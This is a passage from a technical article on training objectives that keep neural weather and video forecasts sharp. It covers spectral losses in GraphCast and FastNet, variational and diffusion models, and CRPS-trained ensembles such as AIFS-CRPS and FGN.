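|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
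| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Squared error is lowest at an amplitude of 0.6, where it is 0.64, and rises to 0.80 at full amplitude. The adjusted loss falls from 0.96 to 0.80 over the same range, so it is lowest at full amplitude. Giving fine scales more weight in an ordinary squared error would still leave the lowest value at 0.6.

### Detail in the right amount

Restoring the full amplitude doesn't improve the coherence $C$, and it raises the squared error to $2/(1+C)$ times its minimum. The increase is 5% at a coherence of 0.9, 25% at 0.6, and nearly 100% where the coherence is close to zero. Forecasts of large weather systems therefore lose little accuracy, while forecasts of showers and other small features lose the most.

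If the power of the real map is predictable, the best forecast under the adjusted loss is close to the conditional mean with each wavenumber amplified back to full strength. At a coherence of 0.6, the amplification factor is 1.7. Subich and colleagues filtered the large scales out of two forecasts of Storm Eunice, one from the original GraphCast and one from their tuned version. The remaining structures were very similar, but stronger in the tuned forecast.

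An amplified mean is more accurate than a realistic future drawn at random. If the conditional mean has a coherence of 0.6 with the real map, a random draw has a coherence of 0.36 and a squared error of 1.28, compared with 0.80 for the amplified mean. However, the amplified mean is a single forecast and does not show which features are uncertain.

At scales where the coherence is near zero, there is hardly any predictable pattern to amplify, but the loss still favours full power, so the network has to produce detail that has little connection to what will happen. Subich and colleagues raised the possibility that their model might fill the fine scales with nearly static noise that doesn't depend on the surrounding flow. Such noise could still have a correct spectrum, so they also tested the forecasts in other ways.

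### Fine-tuning GraphCast

Subich and colleagues started from a public version of GraphCast with a quarter-degree grid and 13 levels, which Google DeepMind had trained on squared error with rollouts of up to 72 hours. They had noticed that a network quickly adjusts its smoothing to match its coherence, so they expected a short second round of training to be enough.

They kept GraphCast's weights for each variable and level and changed only the loss. They trained on ECMWF's initial maps from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022. Training began with 25,000 batches of single six-hour steps, followed by 7,500 batches of progressively longer rollouts, up to 12 steps. It took 26.2 GPU-days on four to eight GPUs, about 7% of the GPU-year needed to train a similar model from scratch. They didn't test the adjusted loss from the start of training. It might help a network learn fine scales, but the smoothing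 that squared error encourages might make early training easier.

Subich and colleagues report that tuning improved the model's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different definitions. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost 25% of their power. The tuned model loses a little power at intermediate scales and regains it at finer ones, so a cut-off based on lost power would be extremely sensitive to the exact threshold. Subich and colleagues instead used the point where its long forecasts begin to have too much power, near wavenumber 250. Garg and colleagues cite the change as a larger gain than any from a new architecture. The gain is large, but the eightfold ratio compares the onset of smoothing in one model with the onset of noise in the other.

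A version that the group tuned only on single steps had more excess power, starting near wavenumber 90 (about 450 km), and its long forecasts were less coherent with the real weather at every scale. Training on longer rollouts suppressed much of this noise but probably also caused the slight smoothing at intermediate scales. The group suggests that rollout training requires each forecast map to be both accurate and a good starting point for the next step, while the adjusted loss directly affects only the accuracy.

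To check that the gain didn't come simply from extra training, they repeated the same schedule with squared error and with absolute error. Both models' forecasts remained too smooth, although absolute error moderately sharpened features at wavelengths from about 250 to 1,250 km.

### Lagged ensembles

A forecast with realistic variation should be useful as part of an ensemble. Since GraphCast gives only one forecast per starting state, the group combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, all valid at the same time. Small differences between the starting states grow, so the forecasts spread out. The group scored these lagged ensembles with CRPS, where lower is better. The table gives the scores when the middle forecast had a lead time of five days.

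| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Tuned, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Tuned, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Tuned, adjusted loss, single steps | 94.7 | 0.721 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| Tuned, adjusted loss, up to 12 steps | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

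The adjusted loss with long rollouts had better CRPS than the original for three of the four variables and the same CRPS for wind. Absolute error scored almost as well for geopotential and temperature, and better for humidity and wind, although its maps were still too smooth. CRPS is therefore not a strong reason to choose the adjusted loss over absolute error. The version tuned on single steps had more spread than the original, but its forecasts were less accurate and its CRPS was worse for every variable, by 12% for geopotential.

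Lagged ensembles are also an imperfect test, because the oldest forecast is four days older than the newest but counts equally. The group thinks this favours the original model at short lead times. Its older forecasts are smoother, so they do less harm to the average.

### Storms, wind and rain

The clearest benefit is more realistic storm strength. Large-scale winds steer a tropical cyclone, so a smooth model can predict its path well. The cyclone itself is much smaller, and smoothing weakens it. For Hurricane Ian in September 2022, both the original and the tuned GraphCast predicted the storm's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak.

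The same held for all tropical cyclones in forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022. The original model's storms were too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The tuned model's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's initial maps, which are somewhat weaker than observed. The two models' position errors were equivalent. The tuned model adds strength in the right place here, because a storm's position is much more predictable than the showers within it.

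Five-day forecasts of surface wind at North American weather stations also became more realistic. The original model's winds were too weak across the whole range, especially in summer. Forecasts of temperature extremes near the ground hardly changed. These extremes depend strongly on elevation, which GraphCast receives as a fixed input, so the original model had hardly smoothed them.

The results were weakest for rain, whose CRPS got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rain being local and never negative. The argument for comparing power and coherence at each wavenumber works best when the waves behave like independent, normally distributed values, and the waves in a rain map don't.

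### FastNet and the cost in accuracy

In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) applied the adjusted loss to a global network from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The network has a residual output and a grid of about 1°, coarser than GraphCast's. The team first trained it on squared error, including rollouts of up to three days, and then on the adjusted loss.

The loss formula has no settings to tune, but using it in FastNet required extra weights. Without them, humidity and north-south wind counted too much, and temperature and geopotential too little. To correct this, one set of weights divides each variable's loss by that loss's typical value for two maps six hours apart. Another set increases the contribution of high wavenumbers, where the power is so small that errors would otherwise hardly affect the total.

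The version trained with the adjusted loss had a root mean squared error (RMSE) only a few percent higher than the version trained on squared error alone. By the formula above, full amplitude raises RMSE by 2.6% at a coherence of 0.9 and by 5.4% at 0.8. A small overall increase is therefore plausible, because the total error depends mostly on large, fairly predictable weather systems. The adjusted version's forecasts kept realistic power over a much wider range of scales, while the squared-error version lost power from about wavenumber 10 upwards.

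The adjusted version of FastNet also forecast Hurricane Ian with a more realistic structure and, from a lead time of about five days, more accurate peak winds than the squared-error version. Both versions underestimated the drop in pressure at the centre, probably because of the coarse grid. In 2022's strongest winds, the squared-error version more often combined pressure that was too low with wind that was too weak, which is physically inconsistent. The adjusted version tended to underestimate both the drop in pressure and the wind, but was also more likely to overestimate the wind in some extreme cases.

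The adjusted loss didn't remove every fault in the spectrum. Both versions had too much power near wavenumber 100, which corresponds to the 2° spacing of the network's internal mesh. This excess grew with lead time and partly offset the missing power, so for some variables a measure of total spectral error improved as the forecast went on. To avoid this effect, Dunstan and colleagues also calculated the measure using only wavenumbers up to 50.

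On maps of wind calculated from the pressure field, the excess power appeared as a honeycomb pattern. The team removed it by adding the differences between neighbouring grid points to the loss, which gives errors at fine scales more weight. This worked best when the term was used throughout pretraining. Adding it only during fine-tuning quickly worsened RMSE and took a long time to reduce the pattern. On its own, the change still increased RMSE. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán in November 2023, for example, the model trained with it put the storm's centre too far west at long lead times. A version that combined both changes with a separate treatment of wind speed and direction had almost the same RMSE as the model trained on squared error, with a better spectrum and no visible honeycomb pattern.

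The adjusted loss can also serve as a test score that doesn't reward smoothing. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for networks that emulate the climates of exoplanets, reports the square root of this loss alongside RMSE. Across methods and test sets, the adjusted score was 9% to 14% higher than RMSE, and the ranking of methods stayed nearly the same. Smoothing therefore didn't give any one method a large advantage, probably because all of them smoothed to a similar degree.

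### Matching the spectrum alone

A simpler loss can ignore position and compare only the power at each scale. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, group the wavenumbers into $N$ bins and compute the energy $E$ in each:

$$L_{\mathrm{BSP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{E_x(i)+\epsilon}{E_y(i)+\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

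Because the loss uses ratios, a 20% error counts the same in a weak bin as in a strong one, except that the constant $\epsilon$ reduces the influence of bins with almost no energy. But any map with the right energy in every bin has zero loss, even if all its storms are in the wrong place, so the loss needs to be combined with squared error. The result depends on the relative weight of the two terms.

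For the band in the earlier table, which has a coherence of 0.6, the best amplitude is 0.67 with a weight of 0.1 on the spectral loss and 0.91 with a weight of 1. In bands with little energy, the squared error is much smaller but the ratio is not, so the same weight raises their amplitude almost to full strength.

The group tested the loss on several chaotic systems, including the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a wavy pattern along a line. They trained a small recurrent network to predict this pattern one step at a time. Adding the spectral loss reduced the forecast's RMSE from 0.211 to between 0.131 and 0.163, depending on $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ set to zero, the average relative error in the spectrum fell from 2,283 to 0.36. Missing power alone can't give a relative error above 1, so the original network must have added far too much power at some scales. This experiment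 therefore mainly shows that the loss can remove noise. Of the four $\epsilon$ settings, the one with the lowest RMSE had the largest spectral error, so choosing $\epsilon$ involves a trade-off.

In a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence, a network trained on squared error over several steps became unstable in long rollouts. With the spectral loss, it stayed stable and kept a realistic spectrum for 900 steps, but its correlation with the true flow didn't improve significantly. In three-dimensional turbulence, a U-Net trained with the spectral loss was less blurred than the other U-Nets tested over 30 steps, about one cycle of the turbulence, and had much more realistic energy at fine scales. These tests show that the loss can keep a flow statistically realistic after its exact path has become unpredictable. This is more useful for simulating turbulence than for forecasting a particular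 storm.

NeuralGCM, a global weather and climate model from Google, uses a filter to avoid penalising unpredictable detail. It combines a physics-based solver for large-scale motion with a neural network for processes too small for the solver's grid. Its developers measured how quickly ECMWF's physics-based forecasts lose accuracy at each wavenumber. For each lead time, they then removed the unpredictable wavenumbers from both the forecast and the real map before calculating squared error, so smoothing the forecast at those scales no longer reduces the error.

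A second term compares the amplitude at each wavenumber up to a cut-off, without using position. Further terms cover average bias and the model's internal representation, so the deterministic version has five terms with hand-chosen weights. The spectral terms contributed little to the total loss, but the developers found that they made the forecasts sharper. Their small contribution may have been enough because the solver also transfers energy from large scales to small ones. Subich and colleagues point out that NeuralGCM's design makes it hard to tell how much of its sharpness comes from the losses rather than the solver.

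### Regional maps

Spherical harmonics describe the whole globe, so they don't suit a forecast for a single country. A Fourier transform works on a flat rectangle, but it treats the map as if it repeated in every direction. Its waves also extend across the whole region, which makes errors hard to locate. Subich and colleagues suggested wavelets instead. A wavelet is a short ripple that covers only a small area, so its strength describes detail of one size near one place.

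In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), Chappell, Arana and colleagues tested this idea in an experimental version of FastNet. This version forecasts the UK on a 1.5 km grid and the rest of the world on a grid of about 31 km. The team split each regional map into wavelets of several sizes and six orientations, plus a smooth remainder. For each size and orientation, they computed power and coherence over the region and put them into the adjusted loss. They used an ordinary squared error for the remainder.

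The loss was tested on a real temperature map to check that it responds to the right scales. When the map was blurred with a Gaussian filter three grid cells wide, about 81% of the loss came from two of the finer wavelet sizes and almost none from the smooth remainder. When the map was instead replaced with the one from six hours earlier plus added noise, the remainder accounted for 80% of the loss.

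The group then compared forecasts for all of 2023 from three versions of the regional model, one trained on squared error, one on an adjusted loss with Fourier waves, and one on an adjusted loss with wavelets.

| Test | Squared error | Adjusted loss, Fourier | Adjusted loss, wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and rain power at fine scales, 24 hours | Clearly too low | Partly restored | Closest to the reference |
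| Heaviest rain | Most underestimated | Less underestimated | Least underestimated |
| RMSE | Slightly lowest | Worse than with wavelets | Close to squared error |

The wavelet version also did better than the squared-error version on a test that allows for small displacements. The test treats the grid points around each weather station as an ensemble and scores them with CRPS. The gain was clearest for wind near the ground. Chappell and colleagues caution that a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model predicted the right feature slightly out of place, because more realistic local averages or variability could also improve the score.

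Wavelet training also nearly removed the excess power linked to the internal mesh, which the adjusted loss had left in place in the global FastNet. All three versions still underestimated the most intense rain, and their maps of six-hour rainfall lacked some of the long streaks that moving showers leave.

The loss may explain part of the missing rain. In the band example, the real amplitude was always 1. Suppose instead that it is 0.5 on half of the days and 1.5 on the other half, and the network can't predict which. With a coherence of 0.6 in both cases, the best amplitude under the adjusted loss is 0.71, not much above the 0.60 that minimises squared error. The loss penalises too much power more than too little, so a network that can't predict how much power there will be does better to predict less. Fine-scale power over the whole globe changes fairly little from day to day, but the amount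 of rain over one country can change enormously.

A spectral loss can also limit how much detail a model adds. *Vernier* (2026) describes a model that estimates surface wind on scales below a kilometre from a coarser wind field, learning from weather stations. In five bands from 200 m to 3.2 km, its loss penalises power only above 2.5 times that of a reference based on the coarser field. Without this limit, the model had the lowest wind speed error at the stations, but this didn't guarantee that the detail between them was real, because the model copied much of an input embedding, a learned set of numbers, into the wind. On flat ground, the embedding explained 71% of the detail the model added between 200 and 800 m.

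Some ensemble models now also use spectral terms. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes a regional model whose CRPS loss includes a spectral term to encourage the right spread at each scale.

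## Generating several possible futures

A spectral or adversarial loss can sharpen a single prediction, but that prediction still shows only one future. The simplest way to model the range of futures is to predict a spread as well as a mean for each pixel, but this does not remove the blur. Latent-variable predictors, diffusion models and ensembles trained on CRPS instead produce complete frames that differ from one draw to the next.

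### A mean and a variance for each pixel

Besides their attention-based skip connections, Ditria and Drummond tested a loss that allows for uncertainty. Their network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every pixel. For a pixel with real value $y$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

A larger predicted variance shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for a given error, but it also raises the second term. For a given input, the expected loss is lowest when $\mu$ is the conditional mean and $\sigma^2$ the conditional variance. In the example of a bright dot in one of four pixels, every pixel gets a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.19, so the mean frame is the same uniform grey that squared error gives. Drawing a random value for each pixel produces speckle, because the model contains no information about how the pixels vary together.

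The loss changes the course of training because the same error counts 25 times as much in a pixel with a predicted variance of 0.01 as in one with a variance of 0.25, so the predictable parts of the picture dominate. This can also make training unstable. An error of 0.5 in a pixel with a predicted variance of 0.01 gives a loss of about 20, compared with 0.25 for plain squared error. Ditria and Drummond therefore added a term $\alpha/\sigma^2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The best variance is then the expected squared error plus $\alpha$, so it can't shrink to nearly zero.

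The experiments used street scenes of 64 × 64 pixels. Replacing squared error with the stabilised loss lowered the squared error of the next frame from 0.0266 to 0.0111 and the perceptual error LPIPS from 0.59 to 0.47. The same mean prediction minimises both losses, so the network trained on squared error must have been far from that mean, and at least part of the gain came from better training. When a perceptual loss was also used, the uncertainty loss hardly changed LPIPS but lowered FVD over ten steps from 1,090 to 927.

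### Encoding the prediction error

A latent variable is a short list of numbers $z$ that a network receives along with the past frames. If $z$ indicates which future to draw, the output that minimizes squared error is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, z]$, the average of only the futures that share that $z$, instead of the average of all possible futures. The recordings do not include $z$, so training has to produce a suitable one for each example.

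Henaff, Zhao and LeCun (2017), in *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks*, obtained $z$ from the error of a deterministic model. They first trained a network $f$ with $z$ set to zero:

$$L_d = \sum_i \lVert y_i - f(x_i, 0)\rVert .$$

After enough training, the remaining error $y_i - f(x_i,0)$ should contain mostly what the past frames can't predict. A second network $\phi$ compresses this error into a few numbers, and training continues with

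$$L_c = \sum_i \big\lVert y_i - f\big(x_i,\ \phi(y_i - f_-(x_i,0))\big)\big\rVert ,$$

where $f_-$ is a frozen copy of the deterministic network. The code has to be small, because a large one could carry the whole error and the network would simply add it back. Henaff and colleagues used two numbers for the video game Breakout, eight for two other games and for a robot poking objects, and 32 for simulated driving.

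In Breakout, the player's paddle can move either way. The deterministic network drew a paddle that grew increasingly diffuse against a sharp background. The full model drew a well-defined paddle that moved differently with different codes. In the robot videos, the deterministic network blurred the object without moving it, while the full model put it in several neighbouring positions.

To predict from new frames, Henaff and colleagues pick a code at random from those that $\phi$ computed for the training set. This is simple, but the choice doesn't depend on the new frames. A code that came from a paddle moving left can be drawn when the paddle is already at the left wall. They scored the model by the best of several predictions, which shows whether any of them comes close to the real future but doesn't penalise implausible ones.

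### The variational bound, term by term

*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* describes a model that learns the codes and a rule for drawing them together. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the real future $y$:

$$\log p(y \mid X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid X,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid X, z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid X, y)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

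Here $q$ is the distribution given by an inference network, which receives the whole clip, including the future frames, and returns a mean and a spread for each number in $z$. During training, the model draws $z$ from $q$ and passes it to the predictor. When the future is unknown, the model draws $z$ from the prior, $p(z)$, which in this model is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1.

The first term measures how well the predictor reproduces the real future when given a code containing information about that future. If the predicted pixels follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, this term is the squared error multiplied by a negative constant.

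The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a charge for the information in the code. For one number with mean $m$ and spread $s$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\big).$$

A code that always has mean 0 and spread 1 has no penalty and carries no information, while one with mean 2 and spread 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. Without this penalty, the inference network could encode the real frame in $z$, and the model would fail once it had to draw $z$ from the prior.

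In practice, training minimises squared error plus $\beta$ times the charge. For the bright dot, a code that always identifies the right pixel has a charge of at least $\log 4 = 1.39$ and reduces the squared error from 0.75 to 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total can fall from 0.75 to 0.14. With $\beta = 1$, it would be at least 1.39, so the model gets a lower total by ignoring the code and predicting a grey frame. A model with latent variables can therefore produce the same blur as one without them.

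In the experiments, the model usually ignored $z$ when the group trained all parts at once. They then split training into three phases. The predictor trained alone in the first phase, the inference network joined without the penalty in the second, and the weight of the penalty rose slowly from zero in the third. Over five runs, this reached a much lower error, and more consistently, than training everything at once. The inference network also had to receive the future frames, because when it had only the past ones, $z$ contained nothing new and the predictor ignored it.

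The group tested the model on artificial videos in which a shape starts in the centre and moves in one of eight directions. Given only the first frame, a deterministic network trained on squared error predicted the average of all eight futures. The model with latent variables never moved the shape in a direction outside those eight, but some of its samples still averaged more than one future. The group attributed this to overlap between the latent codes for different directions. If the same $z$ stands for both left and up, the best output for that $z$ is a mixture of the two.

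### Learned priors

A fixed prior gives every moment the same randomness, although the future is often predictable for most of a clip. Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, use the example of a bouncing ball, whose path is nearly certain until it hits the ground. They replaced the fixed prior with a network that computes the mean and spread of the code from the past frames:

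$$\sum_{t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q}\log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, z_{1:t}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid x_{1:t})\,\Vert\, p_\psi(z_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The penalty at each step now depends on how much the code's distribution differs from the prior, which is predicted from the past frames. While the ball is in the air, both distributions can be narrow and close together. At the bounce, the prior can widen, so different draws give different frames.

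Denton and Fergus tested this on videos of handwritten digits that bounce off the walls at a random angle and speed. A deterministic network with the same design predicted sharp digits until one hit a wall, and then that digit blurred. In samples from the full model, the digits stayed sharp and left the wall in different directions. The samples varied little before a collision and widely after it, as the real videos did. The model needed no separate training phases, and on real videos its frames were much sharper than those of the earlier model with a fixed prior. Denton and Fergus attribute the easier training to inferring a new distribution for $z$ at every frame, instead of one from the entire clip.

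The spread of a learned prior can also serve as a measure of uncertainty in the loss. Chatterjee, Ahuja and Cherian (2021), in *A Hierarchical Variational Neural Uncertainty Model for Stochastic Video Prediction*, compute from it a single number $b_t$ for each frame, and replace the squared error with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,b_t \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert^2 - \log b_t\,\big].$$

This works like the variance for each pixel, but with one value for the whole frame. A plausible prediction that differs from the recording then changes the network's weights less. Chatterjee and colleagues found the largest benefit with little data, for example when they trained on 2,000 robot videos instead of the full 40,000.

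All these models still output the average frame for a given code. Any uncertainty that the code doesn't capture appears as blur, as does any detail that the decoder is too weak to produce.

### Why a denoiser gives sharp samples

Diffusion models also train on squared error, but they generate a frame in many small steps. During training, the network estimates a real future frame $y$ from the past frames and $x$, a copy of $y$ with random noise of known strength $\sigma$ added. Its best estimate is the average of all the futures that could have led to $x$.

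A single pixel shows how this works. Suppose its future value is −1 or +1 with equal probability. A noisy value $x$ is more likely to have come from the nearer of the two, by a factor of $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$ in favour of +1. The average of the two values, weighted by these probabilities, is

$$D(x,\sigma) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With noise of strength 3 and $x = 1$, the best estimate is 0.11, close to the plain average of 0, because the noise hides nearly all the information about which future $x$ came from. With noise of strength 0.5 and $x = 0.8$, the best estimate is 0.997, because a value of 0.8 is then very unlikely to have come from −1. Minimizing squared error still gives an average, but when the noise is weak, almost all the weight in that average is on one future.

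To generate a frame, the model starts from strong noise and works down. At each step, the network estimates the clean value $D$, and the sampler moves part of the way there, to a lower noise strength $\sigma'$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x - D).$$

Starting from $x = 1$ at strength 3, the estimates at strengths 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are 0.11, 0.17, 0.41, 0.94 and 1.00. The first estimates are blurred, but each one moves $x$ slightly towards one of the two real values, and the later estimates get closer to that value. A negative start leads to −1 in the same way, so repeated sampling gives both futures equally often.

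The noise is equally strong at every scale, while real pictures have much more power at large scales. Large features therefore emerge from the noise first, and the network fills in fine detail to match them. It estimates all the pixels together from a noisy version of the whole frame, so neighbouring pixels can end up showing the same future.

### GenCast

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a diffusion model that forecasts more than 80 global weather variables for 15 days, in 12-hour steps on a quarter-degree grid. Each step starts from fresh noise, and the finished map becomes input for the next step. Repeating the rollout with different noise gives an ensemble of forecasts. Price and colleagues found the model more skilful than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, level and lead time they compared.

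The spectra of GenCast's forecasts are close to those of real maps, apart from a possible excess at the smallest scales. Producing this detail requires running the network repeatedly. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* reports that 10 to 100 denoising steps are usual for each forecast step, whereas a deterministic network runs only once.

### Too few steps bring the blur back

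Denoising in fewer steps saves time, but the pixel example shows the risk. Each run in the table starts from $x = 1$ at strength 3, and its last estimate is the result.

| Noise strengths at which the network runs | Evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5 | 1.00 |

A single evaluation gives nearly the same answer as a deterministic network trained on squared error, because its output averages nearly all possible futures. With two evaluations, the result is still far from either real value. A real frame has many more than two possible futures, so it can need many more evaluations.

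Interactive video also limits the number of steps. At 24 frames per second, a model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. If it generates frames one at a time and needs 50 network evaluations for each, every evaluation must take less than a millisecond.

A single network evaluation can produce a sharp prediction. In the example, a network could learn to map every positive starting value directly to +1 and every negative one to −1. But ordinary denoising doesn't teach this mapping, so a fast generator needs a different training objective.

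### Sharpening a finished rain forecast

A diffusion model can also repair a forecast that another network has already blurred. Gong, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *PostCast*, treat a blurred rain map $y'$ as a sharp map $y$ that has passed through a small filter $K$:

$$y' = K * y .$$

One diffusion model was trained on radar maps from five collections, without any forecasts, so it learned only what sharp rain looks like. To sharpen a forecast, the model runs 1,000 denoising steps. At each step, it estimates a clean map, blurs the estimate with a 9 × 9 filter and compares the result with the forecast. The filter starts with random values, and the model uses the difference at each step to correct both the map and the filter. Because the filter adapts to each forecast, the same model works for different networks and lead times.

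The table gives the critical success index (higher is better) of TAU, a deterministic network, for forecasting rain above 30 mm per hour on Hong Kong radar maps 72 minutes ahead. In the lower rows, a forecast of heavy rain counts as correct if heavy rain fell anywhere in the same block of pixels.

| Block size | TAU | TAU with PostCast |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 0.064 | 0.127 |
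| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.104 | 0.289 |

Sharpening nearly tripled the score for large blocks but hardly changed it for single pixels. PostCast restores heavy rain in roughly the right area, but it can't recover exact positions that the forecast never contained.

Gong and colleagues also compared PostCast with two diffusion methods that train on pairs of blurred forecasts and real maps, using three datasets that were not in the training set. PostCast did clearly better on the two Chinese datasets and about as well as the better rival on the French one. Estimating the blur matters, because in a test on US storms the score for single pixels fell from 0.045 to 0.010 when the initial random filter and the strength of correction were kept fixed.

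The filter is only an approximation, because isolated showers can be much less predictable than the rain band beside them. Gong and colleagues warn that PostCast may also do poorly when the blurred forecast it starts from is inaccurate.

### Training an ensemble on CRPS

An ensemble can also be sharp without any denoising steps. The method is to run the same network several times with different random numbers during training, and to score the results together with CRPS. For one pixel with real value $y$ and $M$ predictions $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the fair version of the score is

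$$\mathrm{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j - x_k| .$$

The first term is the average absolute error. The second subtracts half the average distance between two members, which lowers the loss when members differ. Without the second term, training would move every member to the median.

The table applies the formula to a pixel that will be 0 or 1 with equal probability, with two members.

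| Members | Average fair CRPS |
|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both 0 | 0.5 |
| Two independent random draws of 0 or 1 | 0.25 |
| Always one 0 and one 1 | 0 |

If two members both predict the average, their score is 0.5. Two independent draws have the same average absolute error, 0.5, but they differ half the time, which lowers their score to 0.25. Sharp, varied predictions therefore get a better score than the blurred one, which they don't under squared or absolute error.

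The last row shows why the members must be independent. A pair that always covers both outcomes gets a perfect score, although its members are not random draws from the possible futures. Running the network separately for each member, with its own random numbers, prevents such coordination.

The ordinary CRPS divides the second sum by $2M^2$ instead of $2M(M-1)$. With two members, this halves the reward for spread, so training on it would give an ensemble that varies too little. The fair version has a different weakness, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS*. If one of two members equals the real value, the score is zero whatever the other predicts. Rounding in low-precision training makes such cases more likely. The group therefore mixes 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. In such a case, the mixed score is 0.0125 times the other member's distance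 from the real value, which is enough to pull that member back toward it.

### Noise through the normalisation layers

The network needs a source of randomness, and several weather models add it in their normalisation layers. In conditional normalisation, the gain $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ are no longer fixed after training. A small network computes them from random numbers $z$:

$$b_{c,p} = \gamma_c(z)\,\hat a_{c,p} + \beta_c(z),$$

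where $\hat a_{c,p}$ is the normalised activation of channel $c$ at position $p$. Different random numbers change the strength of the patterns inside the network, so the same weather map leads to a different forecast.

AIFS-CRPS, the basis of ECMWF's operational AI ensemble, draws separate random numbers for each point of its internal grid. Lang and colleagues trained it with two or four ensemble members at a time, first on single six-hour steps and later on rollouts of up to 72 hours. Its forecasts showed no visible blurring after ten days, and their power at fine scales did not fall with lead time, whereas forecasts from ECMWF's earlier network, trained on squared error, lost more of it with each forecast day. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, the new ensemble had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, typically by 5% to 20%. It did worse above the 100 hPa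 level, which had little weight in the loss.

The first version had too much fine detail. Maps of 500 hPa height, which should be smooth, developed wiggly contour lines after many steps. Lang and colleagues traced this to the residual output, which leaves remnants of old detail that build up over a rollout. Their remedy was to smooth the last map before adding the change:

$$x_{t+1} = U(D(x_t)) + f(x_t),$$

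where $D$ reduces the map to a grid of about 300 km and $U$ enlarges it again. The network then has to generate all the fine detail itself, so no remnants can carry over through the addition. With this change, the spectra stayed stable over the forecast, with only a slight excess at small scales.

Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN), described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), use far less randomness. They draw only 32 random numbers per step and feed them to every conditional normalisation layer, which applies the same gains and offsets everywhere on the globe. All the random variation in a map of 87 million values therefore comes from 32 numbers, and it can't differ independently from one grid point to the next.

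FGN also allows for uncertainty in the model itself. The group trained four networks from different random starting weights, and each supplies 14 of the 56 ensemble members. Compared with GenCast on forecasts for 2023, FGN had a better CRPS in 99.9% of cases, by 6.5% on average. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's forecasts made one day closer to the event. A 15-day forecast took just under a minute on one TPU, an eighth of GenCast's time, although FGN is a larger network and takes twice as many steps.

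Its spectra showed no loss of fine detail even after 15 days. Some maps had slightly too much, and maps of humidity high in the atmosphere showed a honeycomb pattern from the internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 numbers may constrain the output too tightly and create false local correlations. One of their trained networks produced unstable forecasts. They discovered this from its average spectra and fixed it by retraining with another random start.

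### Correct pixels in an incoherent map

CRPS scores each pixel separately, so it doesn't measure whether the pixels fit together. If a model lights each of the four pixels in the dot example independently, with a probability of one quarter, every pixel has exactly the right distribution and the CRPS is as good as it can be. But only 42% of the frames contain exactly one dot. About 32% are blank, and the rest contain two or more.

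FGN avoids this problem, though Alet and colleagues note that the loss does not guarantee this. They think that with so few random numbers, shared across the globe, the easiest way to get every location right is to model how locations vary together. FGN still beat GenCast in nearly every case when they scored averages over regions up to 3,800 km wide, which depend on these relationships.

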